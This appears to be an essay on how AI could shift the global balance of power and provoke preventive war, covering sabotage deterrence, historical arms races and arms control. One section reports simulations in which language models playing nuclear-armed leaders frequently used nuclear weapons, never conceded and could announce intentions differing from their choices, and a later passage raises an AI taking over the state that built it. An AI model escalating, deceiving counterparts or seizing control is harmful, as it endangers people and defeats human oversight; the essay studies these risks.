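| The United States keeps a modest lead | No | No |
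| The United States gains a strategic monopoly | No, it already leads | Yes, the first ever |
| China's economy becomes the largest, but American rules remain | No | No |
| Most countries come to depend on Chinese AI and accept Chinese rules | Yes | No |
| China gains a strategic monopoly and uses it to set the rules | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is the most interesting for the claim because nothing in it requires a war. Britain and the United States each rewrote international rules after defeating a common enemy, but a country that supplied the AI on which other governments relied could impose its terms by threatening to withdraw it. To do this, China would have to make its models hard to replace, because a country that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers, or run a free model on its own computers, is difficult to coerce.

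### Whether a company could lead

Private companies, not the government, build the most advanced AI in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined the Group of Seven leaders at their June 2026 meeting, according to the Council's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

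Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and equipment before a competitor caught up. He estimates that these are worth about $400 trillion worldwide. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its stock every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimated one doubling a year, which is far too slow, but he later wrote that he found faster doubling more plausible because a company might first use AI to make its AI much more capable.

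The company would also need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base it could turn to military use. The nearest precedent is the British East India Company, which had its own army, collected taxes and governed much of India. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 and took over its territory and soldiers in 1858. An AI company has no army to resist such a takeover, so its best chance of leading the world would be to gain control of the state that protects it.

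## Whether states would go to war over AI

AI could start a war between great powers without ever making any state a hegemon, because governments act on what they expect to happen. The most direct route would be a preventive attack, in which a state attacks a rival's AI programme to keep the rival from becoming much stronger. The argument that a government would do this has four premises:

- A rival is close to a decisive lead.
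- The government's leaders believe that it is.
- An attack would end the rival's programme, or delay it for long enough to matter.
- Attacking would cost less than falling behind.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

James Fearon, whose bargaining model shows how a shift in power can cause war, doubts that AI could produce a decisive lead over a nuclear-armed state. He gives his reasons in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape retaliation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed almost every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps all working the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse them. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance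 of success. The target would also keep changing the problem by hiding, moving or adding weapons.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, a country whose economy grew enormously through AI could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

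In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung are less sure. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection. He answers that if AI can do anything physics allows, no policy protects against it, and racing to build it makes little sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with such power.

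Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not make conquest possible, but his own bargaining model shows that a state can lose a great deal without being conquered. China or the United States might fear losing its allies, its markets and its say over international rules to a rival, even without being invaded. It is unclear whether preventing those losses would be worth a nuclear war.

### Whether leaders would believe it

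In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for war than how close it really is. Rendall and his co-authors think preventive war is less likely because nobody has experience of superintelligence, so many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction.

President Trump's remark about superintelligence at the United Nations suggests that at least one leader already takes the idea seriously. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to a new, very capable AI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, an aggressive response need not be an attack, and the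 participants did not have to live with the consequences of their recommendations.

There is less reason to think Chinese leaders share this belief. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let American companies build it first, and then to copy their results and put them to use faster. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system that belonged to a private company.

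Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, points out that if leaders who believe in very powerful AI are more likely to attack, researchers who explain its potential to governments may be making war more likely. But keeping governments ignorant would leave them unprepared for AI's other risks.

### Whether an attack would be worth the cost

A government choosing how to attack would face a trade-off between damage and risk. Covert sabotage might never lead to war, but Rendall and his co-authors think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large programme. Missile strikes on data centres would do more damage, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks there must be some level of limited or deniable attack that would not provoke a nuclear response, though nobody knows what that level is.

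Delaying a rival briefly could be valuable if AI is improving quickly. The American lead over China is short enough that sabotage that delayed American developers by half a year might eliminate it. But the United States could sabotage Chinese developers in return, and then both countries would lose time.

Governments have sometimes accepted very large risks to stop a rival from gaining ground. Rendall and his co-authors cite the Cuban missile crisis, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at "1 in 3 to even". Some of his advisers urged him to bomb the missile sites, but he chose a blockade. He thus accepted a risk of nuclear war but avoided the kind of direct attack that a preventive strike on data centres would require.

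Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the danger of preventive war is a reason not to race to build superintelligence. A government races because it thinks superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive lead. If that is true, and rivals understand it, they have a strong reason to attack before the race is over. Anyone who thinks the lead would be big enough to justify a race should therefore expect the race to be dangerous. The argument is sound for a government that is sure of a decisive lead. But a government that thinks such a lead is merely possible might still race as insurance, and its rivals might be too unsure to attack.

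*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), another RAND study, is the most systematic assessment. It considers how large and lasting the shift in power would be, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this framework to three scenarios. It finds that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

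A state with a monopoly on AI may be more likely to attack than a desperate state that has fallen behind, which reverses the usual picture. One possible reason is that the state with the monopoly knows what its AI can do and may be able to use it in the attack. A state that is behind has to rely on a forecast of what AI will do, and would be attacking a stronger opponent.

### What states did in earlier races

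No state has ever gone to war over AI, so the closest evidence comes from rivalries over battleships and nuclear weapons.

| Case | What the worried state did | Did its rival have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the German fleet, 1898–1914 | Built more ships than Germany | No |
| The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Did not attack | No, until August 1949 |
| The United States and the Chinese bomb, 1963–64 | Considered an attack and decided against it | No, until October 1964 |
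| The Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Hinted at an attack on nuclear sites but did not carry it out | Yes, a small number |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Bombed the Osirak reactor | No |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26 | Bombed nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in 2026 | No |

Britain's best opportunity to attack came early in its naval race with Germany, when the German fleet was still small. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the German fleet in port. The king thought he was mad. Britain could afford to stay ahead by building ships, so it had little need to attack, and by 1912 Germany was moving money from its navy to its army. A state that led in AI and was confident of staying ahead would have the same reason not to attack.

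The naval race also shows how badly governments can misjudge a rival, even when counting large ships. In 1909 British politicians warned that Germany might have at least 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers by early 1912, but it had nine by then.

The American nuclear monopoly is the best comparison for a state that reaches a powerful technology first. During it, Bertrand Russell mostly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a proposal for preventive nuclear strikes, and they call Russell a staunch pacifist, although he had supported the war against Hitler. The US government never adopted a policy of preventive war. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought there was plenty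 of time, giving mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, which was in fact tested in 1949. An official review in 1950 rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would have found a surprise attack repugnant.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the finding that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly. But that monopoly was weak, because a few dozen bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union quickly. A state that thought its AI could win a war with few losses would have more reason to attack.

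In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack would probably only delay the programme. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, but left the question open in case war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

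The Americans decided to wait because they expected to remain far stronger than China after the test. Leaders could not make the same judgement about AI if they believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. The case still supports Levy's view that small shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive attack when they cross an important military threshold, of which the clearest is a state's first nuclear weapon. AI development may have no such threshold.

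Only the Sino-Soviet case involves a rival that already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and that summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though China had been testing weapons for less than five years and had few ways to deliver them. American opposition may have contributed to this restraint, so the case does not show how much China's weapons mattered.

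Israel and the United States attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran, neither of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the results were mixed. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme, which ended only after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Inspectors could not afterwards verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and within nine months the two countries had attacked Iran again. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large, distinctive buildings. A government attacking an AI programme would also have to worry about copies of the software, which are much easier to hide than uranium.

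The precedents include attacks on nuclear programmes, but none on the programme of a state that already had nuclear weapons. They suggest that an open attack by China or the United States on the other's data centres is unlikely. They are weaker evidence about covert sabotage, because governments usually keep it secret.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state racing for AI dominance threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it succeeds and endanger everyone if it loses control of its AI. Rivals will therefore be ready to sabotage the project, first by covert interference and then by physical attack if necessary. Each state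 knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make it more stable, they propose that governments state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the data centres to avoid false alarms.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence only requires a state to promise retaliation after an attack, and it works best if the state never has to retaliate. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so a state that threatens it must know when the danger is close, be able to stop the project, and be willing to do so again when the rival rebuilds.

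Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were among the early critics of the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and one of them restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reached a similar conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic, but thought the proposal needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

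In a later essay, Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims, assuming that the United States is ahead, and gives each a rough probability:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

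Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent for the outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. They also give a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not all such cases would be wars, since China could launch a cyberattack and the United States could respond by rebuilding. But 17 per cent is high for a policy meant to keep the peace, and it fits poorly with RAND's finding that war is unlikely. These are one person's guesses, and Delaney admits that the claims affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

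Delaney also gives the best reply to the complaint about missing thresholds. NATO has never said exactly what would lead a member to shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is still cautious. An attacker could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. This works only if the other side reads the signals correctly, as Germany failed to do in July 1914.

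The MAIM proposal works best if AI projects are poorly protected, since that makes them easier to sabotage, but it also makes them easier to steal from. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI, so that it could survive whichever country developed AGI first. This would reduce American fear of falling behind. It would also make a Chinese threat of sabotage less effective, which would weaken the main restraint in the MAIM proposal.

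### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Because researchers cannot run experiments on real governments, some have language models play national leaders instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play one another, two at a time, as leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to match their choice. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

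The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through simulated accidents, although it had already chosen something close to it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

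In every game where one power was rising and the other declining, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. Payne counts this as strong support for power transition theory. Deadlines also made GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. This result resembles the argument that states become dangerous when they think their time is running out.

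The results are weak evidence about states, however. In at least one version of the power-transition scenario, the rising side was told that its opportunity might not come again, so the models' behavior partly reflected their instructions. The models were trained on huge amounts of text, which must include a good deal about Thucydides, deterrence and the Cold War, and they may have reproduced theories from it. The simulation also matches the historical record poorly. Real nuclear powers have gone through several serious crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, and they have often made concessions. Kennedy, for example, secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis.

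Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Such results are therefore more useful as a warning about letting AI advise leaders or decide for them. Rendall and his co-authors worry that a weaker state might automate its nuclear decisions to keep up, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system for launching a retaliatory strike if its leaders were killed. But companies have replaced all three models Payne tested, and newer ones may behave differently.

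### What the older rivalries lacked

Several features of the AI race have no close match in the earlier cases. AI capability, for one, is very hard to measure. Britain could count German battleships, and spy satellites later let the superpowers count each other's missile silos. Rendall and his co-authors write that AI "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. A better training method might put one country ahead without any visible sign. Both sides could then think they were winning, or both could think they were losing, and either mistake could lead to war.

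Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make this worse. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Brundage's argument is stronger, because Kreps's case depends on openness and racing competitors have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

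Advanced chips are easier to count, but most of them come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut American companies off from the chips they need without attacking the United States. It would also hurt China, which could not expect to run captured factories without foreign equipment and the cooperation of their engineers. Rendall and his co-authors think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The nearest precedent is probably oil in 1941, when an American embargo helped persuade Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attack Pearl Harbor. But oil came from many countries, and damaged wells were much easier to repair than a chip factory would be.

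Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI data centres simply because they had become important to its economy and armed forces. In 1964 the United States similarly decided to reconsider striking China's nuclear sites if war came for another reason. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue more broadly in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that research on AI and war has mostly ignored smaller wars that could draw in the great powers.

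Private developers make it harder for a government to reassure its rivals. Krupp and Vickers built warships for profit, but governments decided how many to buy. American AI companies decide what to train. Even if a president sincerely promised China that the United States would not seek a decisive lead, the president might not know what every company was doing, and a later president could take over whatever they had built.

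The last difference is that an AI, unlike a battleship, might take over the country that built it. Rendall and his co-authors argue that the AI itself might win an AI race, in which case no state would become the new hegemon. That risk gives a government a reason to stop a rival's project even if it trusts the rival's intentions. It also gives both governments a reason to slow down, because a country that loses control of its own AI gains nothing by finishing first.

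### The case for arms control

Niall Ferguson, who regards the AI race as barely controlled, argues for arms control. Great powers have limited their arms before, though seldom quickly. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had had the bomb for 23 years. Great powers agreed to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 more quickly, but only after a world war.

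Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that AI is poorly suited to this kind of agreement. Inspectors can recognise a missile silo or a uranium plant, but military and civilian AI are often the same. Checking what a data centre is doing would expose commercial and military secrets that no government wants to share. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI systems recognisable. Companies would have a reason to join because the cartel could exclude outsiders from valuable markets.

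Their proposal would help with drones and other weapons that use AI. It would do less about the fear behind preventive war, which is of a general system that could design both weapons and medicines. Limiting the computing power used for training would address that fear more directly. Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell what a data centre is being used for from visible signs alone, and would add audits, backed by controls on who can buy the newest chips. Such controls are feasible partly because few factories can make those chips.

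Fearon suggests starting with a narrower agreement to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, which the United States and China both want to prevent. Similarly, in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons before they agreed to limit their own. He expects verification to be much harder this time, because the research that could help make biological weapons also leads to new medicines.
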